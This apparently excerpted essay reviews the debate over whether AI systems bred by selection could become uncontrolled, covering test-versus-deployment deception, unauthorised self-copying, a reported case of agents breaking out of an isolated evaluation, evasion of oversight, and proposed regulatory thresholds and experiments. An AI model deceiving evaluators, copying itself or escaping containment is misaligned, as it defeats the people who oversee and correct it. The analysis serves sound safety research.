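Boudry condensed his case into a PNAS commentary, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered it in July in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

If a system fails on a proportion *p* of occasions, and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 such tests, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or about 300 failures in a million uses.

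The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. The blog post *Evolving AI* (2026) raises the possibility that a system that had evolved to deceive would behave well in an isolated test environment until people released it. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the deception.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that developers may not understand the systems they select, but he points out that dog breeders knew nothing of genetics either. This shows that people can breed safely without understanding the mechanism, at least when mistakes are small and slow to spread. AI may not meet that condition, because a faulty model may run in millions of copies, while a badly bred dog can bite only the people near it.

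The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain further abilities, including replication. Boudry says that language models only appear to deceive, because they continue a story in the style of the human writing they learned from. He argues that in biology a deceiver or its genes benefit from the deception, whereas a deployed model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. Companies also retrain models that they catch deceiving people. But when a developer keeps the models that pass a test, their future does depend on the test, and a model that passes by deceiving benefits as much as an honest one. Retraining models after catching them could make them honest or just harder to catch.

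Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They think policy should address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. In April their paper said that no known agent could fully replicate itself, but by July they were citing reports that AI systems had copied themselves without permission.

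Boudry thinks the precautionary principle counts the risks of a technology but neglects the harm of doing without it. He blames it for deaths from coal pollution where governments rejected nuclear power, and for deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic when countries suspended a useful vaccine. But he accepts special caution about irreversible catastrophes and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides largely agree about the ecosystem scenario. Their disagreement over precaution matters more for experiments still under human control, where the benefits of going ahead may be large.

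### Whether open-endedness loosens control

In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code and a program keeps an archive of the results. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that techniques like this are "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario, emphasising that the system explores in an open-ended way and that the agents improve the skill they use to improve themselves. Boudry replies that the system's designers chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce, and that no agent reproduces on its own.

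Boudry is right about this system. Its archive makes the search more open-ended without giving the agents any more control over their own copying. Chromaria and POET also search for variety while leaving all the copying to the designer.

Müller and his co-authors still have a point about the trait under selection, which could eventually make breeding harder to control. The Darwin Gödel Machine breeds agents for skill at writing and changing software, and an agent would need the same skill to copy itself elsewhere or interfere with its own evaluation. A system that bred coding agents towards one fixed target, with no open-endedness, would carry the same risk.

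People who build open-ended systems have worried about control for other reasons. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune (who later helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine) and Joel Lehman described a tension between control and creativity. An open-ended search is useful because it finds things its designers didn't expect, but this also makes its results hard to predict and steer. In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues argued that open-ended AI is hard to keep predictable, under control and in line with human aims because it keeps changing and building on its own results.

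These concerns apply even when people control every copy. A designer who cannot predict the next generation can still refuse to copy it, but only after noticing that something is wrong. Open-endedness makes problems harder to notice, because nobody can write a test for a kind of behaviour that nobody has imagined.

More searching can also make a bad test more harmful. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, modelled populations in which each individual chooses one of two actions, and the environment determines which action lets individuals reproduce in that generation. Suppose the first action works in a proportion *p* of generations. The population grows fastest in the long run if a proportion *p* of its members choose that action, because some members can then reproduce whatever happens. If a proportion *f* choose it instead, the loss in growth per generation, measured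 in natural logarithms, is:

*R* = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

If *p* is 0.8 but the evaluator rewards agents for approaching 0.6, a population that reaches 0.6 gets a perfect score, while *R* is about 0.092. After 50 generations, it would typically be about 1 per cent as large as a population that had aimed at 0.8. Lo and Zhao found that agents which generate and test more variants of themselves reach the wrong target sooner. In their model, natural selection can eventually correct the error, because it acts on actual reproduction. This correction is less reassuring for AI, because the behaviour that leaves the most copies may not be what people want.

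Müller and his co-authors expect AI to evolve faster than living things because AI systems can pass on what they learn and borrow or design improvements, without waiting for lucky mutations. In Lo and Zhao's model, inheriting learned improvements speeds up adaptation when learning is effective enough, and letting agents search among variants speeds it up further. Boudry and Friederich call AI evolution less Darwinian because of much the same features. They may be right about the label, but it gives no reason to expect slow change. These features also weaken Boudry's argument that dangerous replicators take ages to evolve, as coronaviruses did in bats.

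Designers could still end up creating an ecosystem by trying to make evolution more open-ended. To get past the limits of fixed tasks, fixed judges and closed worlds, they might let agents edit the rule that chooses parents, use new resources on the internet, or start copies of themselves. Each change gives up some control over selection, containment or copying, but a designer can make one without the others.

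### Endogenous, uncontained and unstoppable

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that fitness is endogenous, that the system is not contained, and that people cannot stop it. *Real-World Robot Evolution* separates some of these issues by classifying evolving robots by whether people assist with selection and whether people assist with reproduction. But the classification doesn't cover whether the population can escape, or whether anyone could stop it if it did.

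The three claims come apart in real cases:

| Case | Is fitness endogenous? | Is it contained? | Can people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No | Yes, in a sandbox | Yes |
| AI models with published weights | Mostly no, since people choose which to copy | No | Nobody can recall every copy |
| Smallpox before its eradication | Yes | No | Yes, after centuries of effort |
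| Antibiotic-resistant bacteria | Yes | No | Not so far |

Natural selection is uncontrolled only if no overseer sets the criteria and no overseer can reliably stop the reproduction. Tierra met the first condition because its fitness was endogenous, but Ray could end a run whenever he liked. Published AI models meet roughly the second, since nobody can recall them, but people still mostly decide which ones spread. A failure of containment therefore makes uncontrolled selection more likely but isn't enough to produce it.

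METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation that should have kept them isolated. One reader of Boudry commented that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The incident is strong evidence that containment can fail, but showing that AI had gone feral in the evolutionary sense would also require evidence that the agents produced variants which reproduced at different rates and passed on their differences.

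Even uncontrolled natural selection might not end in catastrophe. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and their defenders, in which neither side wins for good and obedient AI systems help to hunt the feral ones. But computer viruses are a poor guide to how evolving programs would behave. Boudry and Friederich themselves point out that most viruses reproduce without any source of variation, so their improvements come mainly from hackers. Boudry also notes that parasites seldom wipe out their hosts, but this is limited reassurance, because a host species can survive an epidemic that kills a large part of it.

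### Thresholds and evidence

Regulators would need some way to tell when a system is approaching the ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing an AI system together with the software and services around it, instead of looking only at the model. They list five properties to check:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances on its own
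- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting itself or merging models
- whether rewards, benchmarks, popularity, survival or evasion favour some variants over others
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through browsers, cloud computing or robots

They would also require developers of powerful agents to keep ancestry records, and would make release conditional on firm limits, such as a ban on agents acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. They think regulators should ask, "Can this system become a lineage?"

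The list is a useful start, but its conditions apply to evolution in general, including breeding. The Darwin Gödel Machine has heritable code, variation and selection, so it would meet at least three of the five conditions even though its designer can stop it at any time. The fourth condition groups benchmarks, which people set, with survival and evasion, which nobody has to set. An assessment should therefore also record who can change the criterion for success and who can stop the copying. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of their limits are prohibitions, so someone would still have to decide how much variation or persistence is too much.

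Experiments could test several of the disputed points, including whether breeding for ability erodes control. Researchers could breed one group of coding agents for skill and another from randomly chosen parents, with the same containment and tests for both. They would then put agents from each generation through hidden checks that played no part in selection. If attempts to evade oversight rose with skill, and later generations inherited the tendency, that would support Müller and his co-authors. If a third group, bred for both skill and obedience, became more skilled without becoming more evasive, that would support Boudry.

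A similar comparison would isolate the effect of open-endedness. One version of the system would keep an archive of varied agents and another would always breed from the best, until both reached the same level of skill. If agents in the first version then evaded more checks, variety itself would be making control harder. If agents in both versions evaded checks equally often, skill would be the more likely cause.

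According to Boudry, for deception to count as Darwinian, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations because of a deceptiveness that their descendants inherit. With ancestry records like those Rana and Singh want, researchers could look for such cases among published models. They could also check whether versions spread because of traits users had asked for or traits nobody had noticed.

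Whether people can stop a lineage is the easiest point to check directly. A company could pick one of its agents, order every copy and descendant deleted, and have outsiders search for survivors, including any records that could be used to rebuild the agent. If anything survived in a system its owners believed they fully controlled, that would count against Boudry's confidence in domestication, even if no AI system had ever reproduced on its own.
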